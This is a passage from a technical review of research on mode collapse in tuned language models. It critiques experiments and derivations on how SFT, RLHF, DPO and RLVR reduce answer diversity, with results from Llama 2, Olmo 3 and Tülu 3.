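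The sentiment scores are harder to interpret because the chat model's reviews were about four times as long. Mohammadi scored them with VADER, a program that adds up the values of positive and negative words to get a total *x*, then reports x / √(x² + 15). A short review with a total of 3 scores 0.61. A review four times as long, with the same density of praise, has a total of 12 and scores 0.95. Length could therefore explain some of the bunching near +1, but not the absence of negative reviews.

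The cluster counts are even harder to interpret, because Mohammadi grouped the sentences with k-means but does not explain how he determined that 14 and 6 were the best numbers of clusters. The sample sentences he prints do show that the chat model repeated itself. One cluster consists of emojis, another of variations on "Highly recommend!", and another of sentences that begin by mentioning a busy professional or someone always on the go.

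However, the base model's 14 clusters separate some responses that say nearly the same thing and group others that say opposite things. "This product is great", "This machine is amazing!" and "This coffee machine is great" are in three different clusters, while one cluster includes both a response about a customer whose coffee stays warm at any distance and a response about one whose coffee is always cold. The fall from 14 clusters to 6 therefore doesn't show that the model lost more than half its ideas.

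The chat model wrote longer reviews, which gave it more chances to produce different kinds of sentences, so length alone does not easily explain its lower cluster count. But longer reviews have room for standard parts, such as an introduction of the customer and a recommendation, so the six clusters may largely correspond to the parts of one typical review.

### Two hundred continuations of "Grace Hopper was"

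In the second experiment, Mohammadi gave each model the words "Grace Hopper was", collected 200 continuations of up to 128 tokens, embedded each full continuation and plotted the embeddings with t-SNE. The base model's points were scattered, while the chat model's formed four separate clusters. Mohammadi concluded that the chat model could describe Hopper in only four ways.

He prints one example from each group. The first begins with Grace Hopper's date and place of birth, the second introduces her as a computer scientist and then covers her early life, the third is a numbered list of interesting facts, and the fourth opens with her work on the first compiler and her legacy. All four mention her birth in 1906 and the programming language COBOL. The groups therefore seem to differ mainly in how they open and arrange the material, rather than in their ideas about her.

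Mohammadi identified the groups by looking at the t-SNE plot and did not run a clustering algorithm on the original 384-dimensional embeddings. Since t-SNE can exaggerate gaps and hide outliers, the plot alone does not establish that there are four groups. Even a reliable method could miss a rare fifth description in a sample of 200.

Mohammadi also reports the average cosine similarity between continuations, which was 0.16 for the base model and 0.35 for the chat model. He calculated these figures from TF-IDF vectors rather than from the embeddings. TF-IDF vectors have one dimension for each word in the collection. A word gets a higher value if it is frequent in a text and a lower one if many of the texts contain it. "A pioneer of computing" and "an early computer scientist" have no words in common, so their similarity is 0, although an encoder would place them close together.

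The difference between 0.16 and 0.35 is therefore good evidence that the chat model reused more of its wording, which was part of what Mohammadi wanted to test. It is weaker evidence about meaning, and we can't infer the number of groups from an average. Comparing the similarity within each of the four groups with the similarity between them would have been a more direct check.

Some of the base model's variety also has little value. One printed continuation breaks off its biography to add a quotation from Hopper, as a web page might. Another says she earned a degree from the "University of New York" and a master's from Columbia, but she studied at Vassar and Yale. Invented details like these raise the measured diversity by making the texts less similar. The chat model made mistakes too, including two different birthdays in the printed examples, but repeating the same mistake across responses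 doesn't add variety.

The prompt format may also have affected the comparison. Llama 2's chat version learned to answer messages with special markers around them, and Mohammadi used that format for the customers. For "Grace Hopper was", he gave both models the bare words. This kept the input identical, but few users would prompt the chat model this way. The bare prompt could overstate or understate the narrowing. Janus found that text-davinci-002 collapsed most readily on questions and instructions, the formats it was tuned for, which would suggest that the bare prompt understates it.

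### The "She was not" test

Mohammadi tested whether the four clusters behaved like attractors by taking the opening of the description that begins with Hopper's birth and changing the start of its second sentence from "She was" to "She was not". The chat model then continued the altered text. The first few tokens it generated had low probabilities, but then it returned to one of its familiar descriptions and the probabilities rose again.

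Mohammadi interprets the four descriptions as attractor states. On this view, the chat model resembles an agent that has already decided what to say, and interrupting it only delays that response. He argues that this differs from the effect of a low temperature, because he saw attractors in the chat model at a temperature of 1.0 but none in the base model even at low temperatures.

The test is too easy to support that reading. The first sentence of the biography was still in the prompt, and a phrase such as "not only a mathematician but also a Navy admiral" would return the text to the standard account. A person asked to finish the same text would probably do something similar. The pattern of probabilities also has an ordinary explanation, because "not" is unexpected at that point, and the text becomes easier to predict once the words after it fit it into the sentence.

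Mohammadi gives one example of the chat model returning to the original group after its answer was altered, but doesn't report how often this happens. He also doesn't show how the base model continued the same altered text, so we can't tell how much of the return is specific to the chat model. A stronger test would alter many answers from every group, have both models continue them, embed only the new text, and count how often each model returned to the original group. If the chat model returned much more often than the base model, including after edits that made the familiar continuation awkward, that would support the attractor interpretation.

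### Uncertainty about the next token

The third experiment measured token probabilities directly. Each model continued the sentence "Steve is the CEO of a startup company" 100 times, for up to 64 tokens each time. At each step, Mohammadi calculated the Shannon entropy, in bits, of the five most likely tokens.

The maximum entropy is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits, when all five tokens are equally likely. The average was 1.48 bits for the base model and 0.96 for the chat model, equivalent to choosing among about 2.8 and 1.9 equally likely tokens, respectively. Counting only five tokens probably understates the gap, because a flatter distribution has more of its probability on the tokens left out.

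This result shows that the chat model was more certain of its next word. Mohammadi also argues that this low entropy makes the model incapable of giving answers that vary in meaning, but the numbers don't support that. Over 64 tokens, 0.96 bits per token adds up to about 61 bits, the entropy of a choice among more than a billion billion equally likely texts. A model could also be nearly certain at every step except the one where it chooses a river, a thief or a weaver as its metaphor, and it would still produce three different metaphors. Low token entropy limits variety in wording, but its effect on the range of ideas depends on where in the text the model is still uncertain.

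### The training behind the chat model

The customer attributes, the word overlap and the token entropy all indicate less variety in the chat model, and none of them relies on the t-SNE plot. Together they are good evidence that Llama-2-7B-chat gave less varied responses than its base model on these three prompts at a temperature of 1.0. The experiment compared only one pair of models, so it cannot show that tuned models in general behave this way.

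They also cannot show that RLHF caused the narrowing, although Mohammadi attributes it to RLHF. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes how Meta trained the chat models. After SFT, the team sampled several answers to each prompt and fine-tuned the model on the one with the highest reward score, a method called rejection sampling. In the last round they added PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm used for InstructGPT.

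Only the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, generated the answers for rejection sampling. The smaller models, including the 7-billion-parameter one that Mohammadi tested, were trained on the large model's best answers. Text-davinci-002 was similarly trained on highly rated outputs from other models. The difference between Mohammadi's two models therefore reflects the combined effects of SFT on human answers, training on a larger model's best answers, and PPO.

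One part of his explanation wrongly assumes that Llama 2 had especially few preference labels. He argues that it had little chance of learning suitably varied behaviour from only 4,000, but Touvron and colleagues report that Meta collected more than 1.4 million comparisons. He also argues that human preferences can depend on the whole range of a model's answers, and that a reward for single answers misses this. That argument does not depend on the number of labels.

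The Llama 2 team also tested the effect of RLHF on variety more directly. They gave successive versions of the model, from SFT through the rounds of RLHF, ten creative and ten factual prompts, and sampled 25 responses to each prompt at temperatures from 0.1 to 1.5. They measured variety with Self-BLEU, which scores how many word sequences each response shares with the others. On creative prompts such as "Write a poem", raising the temperature still increased variety after RLHF, much as it did after SFT. On factual prompts, the later versions increasingly gave the same response even at high temperatures.

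"Grace Hopper was" is closer to a factual prompt, so the experiment that produced the four clusters may have tested a case where narrowing is most likely and least harmful. Inventing customers is a more creative task, and the chat model's responses were narrow there too. If RLHF leaves most creative variety intact, an earlier training stage could explain the narrow range of customers. But Self-BLEU measures only shared wording, so it could miss the similarity between customers who are all 32-year-old women if their reviews are phrased differently. Touvron and colleagues also left the base model out of their comparison, so it does not show how much variety SFT had already removed.

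## What reward training does to the spread of answers

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to predict example answers, and its loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the examples. If 40% of the example metaphors compared time to a river, a perfectly trained model would make that comparison 40% of the time. Reward training instead trains the model to earn a high average score, an objective that doesn't reward keeping any particular mix of answers.

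*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) relies on this property of SFT. It measures the collision gap, which is the chance that two of the model's answers match minus the chance that two answers from the target population match. Fine-tuning on data from that population brought the models' answers closer to the population's in all four models tested, at least among outputs the software could parse. SFT can still narrow a model's answers if the examples are narrow, which is the explanation given in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*. Reward training can concentrate answers even with unlimited data.

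### The optimum with a KL penalty

If a model gives answer *y* with probability p(y), and that answer earns a reward r(y), the average reward is Σ p(y) r(y). This average is highest when all the probability is on the answer with the highest reward, so an answer that scores 0.99 would get no probability if the best answer scores 1.

Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model p₀, which is normally the SFT model. The penalty is a coefficient *b* times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ p(y) ln[p(y) / p₀(y)], which is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Training then aims to maximise

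J(p) = Σ p(y) r(y) − b Σ p(y) ln[p(y) / p₀(y)]

The solution is

p\*(y) = p₀(y) exp(r(y) / b) / Z, where Z = Σ p₀(y) exp(r(y) / b)

To see why, take the logarithm of this formula and solve for the reward, which gives r(y) = b ln[p\*(y) / p₀(y)] + b ln Z. Substituting this into the objective leaves

J(p) = b ln Z − b Σ p(y) ln[p(y) / p\*(y)]

The first term doesn't depend on *p*. The sum in the second term is the KL divergence between *p* and p\*, which is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so p\* is the best possible distribution. DPO relies on the same formula.

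Suppose a starting model's answers fall into four groups with shares of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Each answer in the first group gets a reward of 1, each in the second gets 0.5, and the rest get 0. With *b* at 0.25, the formula multiplies the first share by e⁴ (54.6) and the second by e² (7.4), and leaves the other two unchanged. Dividing by the total gives new shares of 0.897, 0.091, 0.008 and 0.004. The effective number of groups falls from 3.6 to 1.5.

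| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 | Effective number | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 3.6 | 0.55 |
| *b* = 1 | 0.58 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 2.9 | 0.71 |
| *b* = 0.25 | 0.897 | 0.091 | 0.008 | 0.004 | 1.5 | 0.94 |
| *b* = 0.05 | 0.99997 | 0.00003 | almost 0 | almost 0 | 1.0 | 1.00 |

Losing the answers in groups 3 and 4 is an improvement, not mode collapse, if they received no reward because they were wrong or incoherent. But the effective number for the first two groups alone also falls, from 2.0 to 1.4 with *b* at 0.25, even though the second group's answers may be acceptable.

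The strength of the penalty depends on the size of its coefficient, *b*, relative to the differences in reward, because doubling every reward has the same effect as halving *b*. A coefficient of 0.05 can therefore be a weak penalty in one study and a strong one in another.

The formula also applies within a group. Suppose two wordings of the river metaphor start out equally common, and the reward model scores one at 1 and the other at 0.9. With *b* at 0.05, the higher-scoring wording ends up with 88% of the pair's total probability. Reward training can therefore reduce the number of groups and also make the answers within a group more alike.

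### Collapse by design

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that the usual objective often has a collapsed distribution as its optimum. If so, better optimisation would not help. Their argument rests on the ratio between the probabilities of two answers:

p\*(y₁) / p\*(y₂) = [p₀(y₁) / p₀(y₂)] × exp((r(y₁) − r(y₂)) / b)

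A small difference in reward becomes a huge difference in probability when *b* is small. If two answers start out equally likely and *b* is 0.001, which the researchers describe as a common setting, a reward advantage of 0.1 makes one answer more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other.

If the rewards are equal, the exponential is 1 and the original ratio stays the same, whatever the value of *b*. This is usual in RLVR, where every correct answer typically earns 1. If groups 1 and 4 both earned 1 in the example above, group 1 would remain four times as common as group 4. The objective preserves the starting model's preference but does not create it, so "designed to mode collapse" better describes the case with unequal rewards. The result also fits *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning*, which reports that during SFT on reasoning tasks, models became more likely to solve a problem on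 the first attempt but less likely to solve it at least once in several attempts, and that reinforcement learning did not reverse this decline.

When a rarer answer has a higher reward, *b* determines which answer is more likely after training. GX-Chen and colleagues simulated a model with two good answers, one with a starting probability of about 1.7% and a reward of 0.75, the other with about 0.26% and a reward of 1. The formula gives them equal probabilities when *b* is 0.132, and in the simulation the more likely answer changed from the first to the second between 0.15 and 0.10. When *b* is 0.01, the formula makes the second answer about ten billion times as likely as the first.

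Some researchers have tried swapping the two distributions in the KL penalty because they believe this "forward" version covers more of the good answers. GX-Chen and colleagues show that the optimum under the forward penalty is b p₀(y) / (Λ − r(y)), where the constant Λ makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the four-group example with *b* at 0.25, this gives an effective number of 1.9 instead of 1.5, so the answers are less concentrated, but most of the variety still disappears. When two answers have equal rewards, the forward penalty also leaves the original ratio of their probabilities unchanged.

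*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) draws the opposite conclusion from the same optimum, that the KL penalty prevents mode collapse. Its reasoning is that an exponential is never zero, so every answer the starting model could give keeps some probability. The conclusion is true if collapse means that answers become impossible. But an answer can remain possible and still be too rare to appear in a pool of responses. In the example with *b* at 0.25, group 4 has a share of only 0.4%, so a pool of 100 responses has a 66% chance of containing none of its answers.

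### When training goes beyond the formula

GX-Chen and colleagues also tested equal rewards on a real model. They asked Qwen2.5-3B for a random integer, either 1 or 2, and rewarded both answers equally if the format was correct. They repeated the training with different penalties and random seeds. In all but one of the runs with an ordinary KL penalty, the model ended up giving only one of the two numbers, usually 1, which the starting model already preferred.

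The formula cannot fully explain this result, because it predicts that the original ratio should survive and that 1 should stay ahead in every run. The collapses onto 2 must therefore have come from the training process. One plausible mechanism is that a number the model happens to draw more often also gets reinforced more often, and a weak penalty does little to restore the balance. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise attributes the pressure to collapse to maximising average reward; the KL penalty only opposes that pressure. The forum post *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation* instead points to the rule that adjusts the model after each answer.

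GX-Chen and colleagues propose a remedy called MARA, which changes the rewards so that all good answers have the same probability at the optimum. It takes a common good answer *z* as an anchor and gives every other good answer *y* a reward of r(z) + b ln[p₀(z) / p₀(y)], which is higher for rarer answers. If the reward for groups 1 and 2 in the example were 1, raising group 2's reward to only 1.07 would make the two groups equally likely. In the two-number task, many runs with MARA produced 1 and 2 about equally often.

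A second experiment used a chat model, Qwen3-1.7B, and a learned reward model. The researchers sampled ten answers to each creative prompt and measured the average cosine distance between the answers' embeddings. They also estimated how many distinct ideas the ten answers contained and scored the variety of short word sequences. GRPO and RLOO are standard reinforcement learning algorithms.

| Training | Average cosine distance | Distinct ideas in ten answers | Variety of word sequences |
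|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 0.220 | 4.01 | 0.413 |
| GRPO | 0.193 | 3.96 | 0.497 |
| RLOO | 0.192 | 3.88 | 0.514 |
| MARA, usual penalty | 0.186 | 4.14 | 0.543 |
| MARA, forward penalty | 0.193 | 4.62 | 0.568 |

The embeddings moved closer together under every method, but the number of distinct ideas hardly changed under GRPO and RLOO, and the variety of word sequences rose. The standard errors are about 0.009 for the distances and 0.25 for the number of ideas, so the small drops from 4.01 ideas are well within the noise. MARA with the forward penalty produced the most distinct ideas, but its cosine distance was no higher than GRPO's. A drop in embedding distance after reward training therefore does not show that the model produces fewer distinct ideas.

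### Summaries before and after RLHF

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) made the first careful comparison of SFT and RLHF in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They trained the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA to summarise Reddit posts, first with SFT and then with PPO, using a KL coefficient of 0.05 and a reward model based on about 64,000 human comparisons. Because the RLHF model started from the SFT model, any difference between them arose in the reward stage. The comparison between Llama 2's base and chat versions could not isolate the effect of that stage.

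For each of 500 posts, the researchers drew 16 summaries from each model at a temperature of 1.0. They measured variety in three ways:

- The embedding measure was the average cosine distance between Sentence-BERT vectors.
- The wording measure counted distinct sequences of one to five tokens, with a correction for length.
- The logical measure used a separate model to judge whether sentences from different summaries contradicted or entailed each other. More contradictions and fewer entailments meant a higher score.

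They then calculated each measure in two ways. Per-input diversity is the variety among the 16 summaries of one post, averaged over all 500 posts. Across-input diversity is the variety among 500 summaries, one for each post. A model that repeated the same summary whenever it was given the same post, but wrote a different summary for each post, would have low per-input and high across-input diversity. If it also wrote about every post in the same style, its across-input diversity could fall too.

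RLHF greatly reduced per-input diversity on the embedding and wording measures. Across-input diversity also fell, but only slightly. Kirk and colleagues interpret this drop as evidence for the kind of mode collapse that Janus described, where a model drifts towards one style whatever the prompt. The logical measure showed no meaningful difference for either kind of diversity. This may reflect the task more than the models, since good summaries of the same post should rarely contradict each other.

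Kirk and colleagues also tested whether the reward model alone could explain the narrower style. In best-of-16 sampling, the SFT model writes 16 summaries and the reward model selects the highest-scoring one, with no further training. Across posts, the selected summaries were at least as varied as ordinary SFT summaries on the embedding and wording measures. The loss of diversity across inputs must therefore come at least partly from the way PPO optimises the model. They did not report best-of-16 results for per-input diversity, where the loss was much larger.

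The researchers found the same general pattern in five sizes of OPT, another family of models. But the evidence for both families comes from summaries of posts, and each post has a limited range of good summaries. Overall, GPT-4 judged the RLHF summaries better than the SFT ones, so some of the lost variety may have consisted of poor summaries. Preliminary tests on instruction following showed no meaningful difference in diversity. Kirk and colleagues suspect that their measures work badly on long answers, and note that RLHF also made the answers longer.

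According to the formula, a larger KL penalty keeps the model closer to its more varied starting point. When the team increased the penalty, quality fell as expected, but per-input diversity unexpectedly fell too. They did not explain the drop in diversity. The formula describes a perfectly optimised model, and theirs may have been far from the optimum after 750 steps of PPO with 80% of its layers frozen. In practice, developers cannot rely on a stronger penalty to restore variety.

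O'Mahony, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2024), in *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, followed a series of models through a controlled tuning process. They distinguished the diversity of a model's next-token predictions from the diversity of its finished outputs, and found that SFT and reward training affected the two differently. Karouzos and colleagues, who studied the same question stage by stage in Olmo 3, cite the paper as attributing collapse in creative tasks to the reward step. As with Mohammadi's entropy figures, certainty about the next token does not rule out variety in the finished answers.

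### Sentences that recur across answers

Answers in one cluster may lie close together partly because they share whole sentences. In *Predicting vs. Acting*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) collected 100 answers to each of 80 prompts from base and RLHF versions of Llama 2. They wanted to know whether the RLHF answers had more in common than their general level of repetition would suggest. They therefore first tried to make the two versions equally varied in their short word sequences, using a top-p of 0.7 for the base model and 0.9 for the RLHF model.

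The match was only approximate. For the 70-billion-parameter models, 49% of four-token sequences were unique in the base model's answers, compared with 44% in the RLHF model's. For the 7-billion-parameter models, the RLHF model had the higher share, at 45% compared with 40% for the base model.

Longer sequences still recurred much more often after RLHF. On average, the most common ten-token sequence for a prompt appeared in 60% of the RLHF answers, almost twice the base model's share. About a quarter of the RLHF answers shared a sequence of 25 tokens, roughly a sentence. The answers varied mostly in the text between these repeated passages, which is why short sequences could look equally diverse in both models.

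Exact matches miss passages that differ by a word, so Li and colleagues also aligned the answers with MAFFT, a program that biologists use to compare protein and DNA sequences. The RLHF answers overlapped more than the base model's at every position, especially near the beginning and end, and the result held for both model sizes. The researchers then looked for "anchor spans", passages of at least 30 characters that appeared at the same aligned position in at least 20% of the answers. When asked about the differences between Python and JavaScript, the RLHF model produced several of these spans in the same order in nearly every answer. In the examples they show, the base model's answers share no such structure.

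The RLHF model was also unusually confident when continuing its own text, giving its most likely next token an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with well below 0.7 for the base model. On text written by people, it was slightly less confident than the base model, which fits the brief drop in the chat model's confidence in Mohammadi's "She was not" test.

Li and colleagues suggest that anchor spans work as a blueprint. An RLHF model is very likely to produce certain sentences, which helps keep a long answer coherent, while a base model's answer may lose coherence with every unusual token. They found that the RLHF model's hidden states allowed better predictions of its next few tokens than the base model's did. But more repetitive text is easier to predict, so this does not show that the model plans its answers around the spans. A simpler possibility is that the reward model scores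 certain phrases slightly higher, and training amplifies that difference in the way the formula describes.

Either explanation would help explain tight clusters, because sentences that appear in most of the answers would make the answers' embeddings more similar, as the shared text did in Pool A. Li and colleagues did not compute embeddings, so the size of this effect is unknown. Many of their prompts also asked for explanations of established facts, where some repetition is expected. They compared base models with fully tuned ones, so the recurring sentences may have first appeared during SFT.

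## Where in training the narrowing appears

Kirk and colleagues showed how reward training changed a model that had already undergone SFT, and Mohammadi compared a base model with a finished chat model. Neither comparison shows how much variety each stage removes. Two studies from 2026 come closer to measuring this because they use model families with a public checkpoint from the end of each stage. Both find that answers to open-ended prompts are already similar by the end of SFT, but one attributes the narrowing to the tuning data and the other to preferences that the base model learned before any tuning.

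### Three routes from one base model

Karouzos and colleagues tested 13 versions of Olmo 3 with 7 billion parameters. One is the base model, and the other 12 come from three training routes:

- The Think models write out their reasoning before they answer. Their SFT data consists of about 2.3 million worked solutions from two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. DPO and RLVR follow.
- The Instruct models answer directly. Their SFT data consists of about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, including several GPT models. DPO and RLVR follow here too.
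- The six RL-Zero models go through RLVR only.

The 15 tasks include summaries, code, mathematics, stories and contested questions, with about 500 prompts for most of them. The researchers removed the reasoning traces before scoring, so the results cover only the final answers. Their main measure was the average cosine distance between the Sentence-BERT embeddings of the 16 answers to a prompt. This distance averaged 0.32 for the base model, 0.12 for the finished Think model and 0.11 for the finished Instruct model. The Vendi Score also fell, from about 3.4 to 1.8, but it is calculated from the same similarities, so it doesn't independently confirm the result.

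The low sampling temperature doesn't explain the gap. The base model's average distance was 0.37 at its recommended settings, so the matched settings lowered it by only 11%.

The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's distance. The last three rows average the per-task figures for the four most open-ended tasks: general instructions (Alpaca), story prompts (WritingPrompts), contested questions (PRISM) and complex requests (WildBench).

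| Route | SFT | DPO | RLVR | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think, all 15 tasks | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct, all 15 tasks | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero, all 15 tasks | none | none | −7% | 93% |
| Think, four open-ended tasks | −60% | −5% | +3% | 39% |
| Instruct, four open-ended tasks | −56% | −10% | −2% | 33% |
| RL-Zero, four open-ended tasks | none | none | −10% | 90% |

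Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the training data affects when the narrowing happens. With only two teacher models, almost all of it happens during SFT. With more varied sources, SFT leaves more variety, which DPO later removes.

The Instruct route starts from the Think model after its SFT stage, rather than from the base model. Variety fell to 38% of the base level during the Think SFT, rose to 62% during the Instruct SFT, and then fell to 39% after DPO and 34% after RLVR. The rise suggests that the data matters, because SFT lowered variety with one dataset and raised it with another. The researchers note that the rise may also reflect what happens when any collapsed model is retrained.

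The recovery was very uneven across tasks. The Instruct SFT restored 89% of the lost distance on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and 71% on news summaries. It restored only 12% on stories, and on WildBench variety fell further. The contrast between the two routes therefore comes mostly from tasks with a limited range of good answers. On the four open-ended tasks, both routes lost most of their variety at SFT.

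Some of the variety that DPO removed from the Instruct model also had little value. A GPT-4.1 mini judge preferred the model's news summaries to the reference summaries in only 20% of cases after SFT, but in 95% after DPO. Over the same step, the average distance between the model's summaries fell from 0.223 to 0.075.

The design cannot isolate the effect of the number of teacher models, because the two SFT datasets also differ in format and in whether they include reasoning, and the two SFT stages began from different models. Karouzos and colleagues mostly say that collapse "co-varies" with the data, which is the most their evidence supports. In their abstract, they make the stronger claim that the data determines it.

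### Reinforcement learning without SFT

The RL-Zero result fits the formula in the previous section, which predicts that equal rewards for all correct answers leave their relative probabilities unchanged. But the 93% figure is weak evidence that reinforcement learning can improve answers without narrowing them, because this training changed little on many tasks. Ettinger and colleagues describe rewards for mathematics, code, precise instruction following and a general mix, with none targeted at creative writing. The judge preferred the RL-Zero stories to the base model's only about half the time. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the RL-Zero models got 50% to 61% right at the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for the Think model.

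On one task where RL-Zero did improve the answers, variety fell sharply. The version trained on the general mix beat the base model on 77% of the Alpaca prompts, and its average distance there was 0.155, about half of the base model's 0.319.

### Wrong answers and correct ones

Training that removes wrong answers lowers the embedding distance, even if the model can still solve a problem in just as many ways. Karouzos and colleagues therefore calculated the distance twice on six tasks with checkable answers, once among all 16 answers and once among only the correct ones.

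On GSM8K, the distance among all answers fell from 0.172 in the base model to 0.051 in the finished Think model, a drop of 0.121. Among correct answers alone, it fell from 0.135 to 0.050, a drop of 0.085. About 70% of the narrowing therefore remains after excluding wrong answers.

The share varies widely between tasks. The researchers put it at 83% for IFEval, which checks whether answers obey formatting instructions, and 57% to 64% for the three mathematics tasks. For the two programming tasks, it was 38% on MBPP and less than 10% on HumanEval. The high share for IFEval makes sense because very different texts can all obey a formatting instruction, so losing some of them means losing valid answers. The low share for HumanEval also makes sense, since the base model solved only 1.6% of the problems at the first attempt and almost all of its variety came from programs that failed.

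The exact shares are less reliable than their order because they depend on the method of calculation. Subtracting the average distances in the paper gives about 65% for MBPP instead of 38%. The average for correct answers also leaves out prompts with fewer than two correct answers, which excludes more of the hard prompts when the model is weaker.

Voting, in which a model answers a question 16 times and takes the most common answer, often improves accuracy, but it helps less if all 16 answers follow the same reasoning. On MATH-Algebra, one RL-Zero model and the Think model with its reasoning turned off both had an accuracy of about 49%. The RL-Zero model's correct answers were twice as far apart as the Think model's, and voting raised its accuracy by 15 percentage points, compared with 7 for the Think model.

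Researchers can't make the same split for stories, because no test identifies the correct ones. The judge preferred the finished models' stories to the base model's in 97% of cases, while the average distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Some of the lost stories were surely bad, but the figures don't show how many.

### Varied words, similar meanings

The wording of stories became more varied over the same training. The wording score, the measure Kirk and colleagues used, rose from 0.23 for the base model's stories to 0.80 for the Think model's. This score can rise while the embeddings move closer together if the stories describe similar events in different words.

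Repetition within a single text lowers the score, so a base model that repeats its own phrases can score badly even if its 16 stories have nothing in common. At its recommended settings, the base model scored 0.36 on stories instead of 0.23, which suggests that low-temperature repetition accounts for part of the gap. The rise was also not universal, since the wording score fell from 0.45 to 0.32 on GSM8K.

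Logical variety, which Kirk and colleagues also measured, changed much less. A score above 1 means contradictions outweigh entailments. For stories, the base model scored 1.16 and the Think model 1.12. On contested questions, the Think model scored 1.04 and the Instruct model 0.95. The researchers could not tell whether the Think model's contradictions reflected different viewpoints or incoherence.

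### Turning off the reasoning

Karouzos and colleagues tested whether the Think models give similar answers because they reason in a fixed format first. They inserted an empty reasoning trace so that the models answered immediately. They report that variety did not recover on any task, and conclude that the narrowing is in the weights, not the format.

Their figures support this for mathematics and contested questions, and for stories the recovery was small. Summaries of Reddit posts are an exception. The finished Think model's average distance on these rose from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. However, the share of summaries that the judge preferred to the reference fell from 38% to 12.5%, so much of the recovered variety may have been poor summaries.

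### Similarity after each stage in two model families

Fortier, Chen and West (2026) asked the same question in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, using the 100 open-ended prompts from Jiang and colleagues. They drew 50 answers per prompt from versions of Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 and calculated the mean pairwise similarity of the answers.

| Model | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3, 8 billion parameters | 0.706 | 0.802 | 0.807 |
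| Tülu 3, 70 billion parameters | 0.732 | 0.819 | 0.815 |
| Olmo 3, 7 billion parameters | 0.790 | 0.822 | 0.831 |
| Olmo 3, 32 billion parameters | 0.812 | 0.837 | 0.837 |

The researchers emphasise that the answers are already similar after SFT, before any preference training, and that later stages make them only modestly more so. This fits Olmo 3 but understates the change in Tülu 3. DPO reduced the cosine distance between the smaller Tülu model's answers by about a third, from 0.294 after SFT to 0.198. The reduction for the two Olmo models was about 15%.

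The prompts that gave the most uniform answers after one stage were nearly the same ones after the next, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.99. DPO and RLVR therefore made answers more alike across prompts in general, instead of affecting a new set of prompts.

Fortier and colleagues left the base model out of this comparison because base models need special prompts before they give coherent answers, which would have made the comparison unfair. Without a starting value, a similarity of 0.79 after SFT could be a large increase or almost no change. The results therefore show that preference tuning is not necessary for high similarity, but not whether SFT caused it. Karouzos and colleagues did include the base model and found a large drop in variety by the end of SFT, though on other prompts and with less well-formed base answers.

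### Planting metaphors in the training data

To find out what SFT contributes, Fortier and colleagues fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. They used 950 general examples from LIMA, a small instruction dataset with no requests for metaphors, and added 30 metaphors to teach the model the form "[topic] is a ...". These metaphors avoided the five test topics (time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope) and the images under study. They then sampled 100 metaphors per topic from the fine-tuned model.

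The model still favoured certain images. It most often compared time to a river, nostalgia to a photograph, doubt to a shadow, language to a map and hope to a compass. On average, the most common image for a topic appeared in 39% of the answers. None of these images appeared in the metaphor examples, so the researchers concluded that the model had learned the preferences before fine-tuning. The examples could still have influenced the result, because Claude wrote all 30 of them and its style may carry over even when its images do not.

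Next, the researchers planted a single metaphor for each topic in the training data and repeated the fine-tuning. When the metaphor used the image that was already most common, that image's share rose to between 48% and 92%, depending on the topic. When it used the sixth most common image, the share reached only 1% to 12%. When it used a deliberately odd food image, such as time as a sandwich or nostalgia as a cupcake, the model did not adopt it. These experiments trained only a small set of added weights, but the food images still appeared in 0% of answers when the researchers repeated that test and updated all the weights.

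From this they argue that SFT can amplify a preference but not introduce one, a claim their own follow-up shows is too strong. When they repeated the sandwich metaphor in the training data, the model began to use it after five to seven copies, while a river metaphor needed only one. SFT can therefore teach a new image, though one the model already prefers is much easier to teach.

The size of the barrier in real training is unclear because the experiment didn't vary the size of the dataset. Five to seven copies are about 0.5% to 0.7% of this small dataset. If the barrier depends on the share of the data, the 2.2 million examples for Olmo 3 Instruct would have to include roughly 11,000 to 16,000 sandwich metaphors, but if it depends on the number of copies, a handful would be enough.

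Fortier and colleagues also suggest that more diverse tuning data might not solve the problem, but they tested only one planted image at a time. A dataset with twenty sensible metaphors for time might spread the answers more widely, even if no single planted image, such as the sandwich, could displace the river.

### Metaphors from base models

The most direct way to test for an existing preference is to sample from the base model. Fortier and colleagues did this with three prompts. The basic one introduced a metaphor about the topic and left the sentence unfinished. The second began by listing three well-known metaphors, such as life as a journey. The third put "Sure! Happy to help." before the basic prompt to imitate an assistant.

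With the basic prompt, Llama's metaphors for time were varied and included a rubber band and a worm. With the other two prompts, a plot of the embeddings showed two tight groups, rivers and thieves. The assistant prompt produced the most similar answers in all three base models tested. For each topic, the table lists the most common image with that prompt and the most common image in Llama after the researchers fine-tuned it without planted metaphors.

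| Topic | Llama 3.1 8B base | Olmo 3 7B base | Qwen3 8B base | Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | river, 87% | thief, 85% | thief, 76% | river |
| Nostalgia | time machine, 30% | blanket, 31% | ghost, 16% | photograph |
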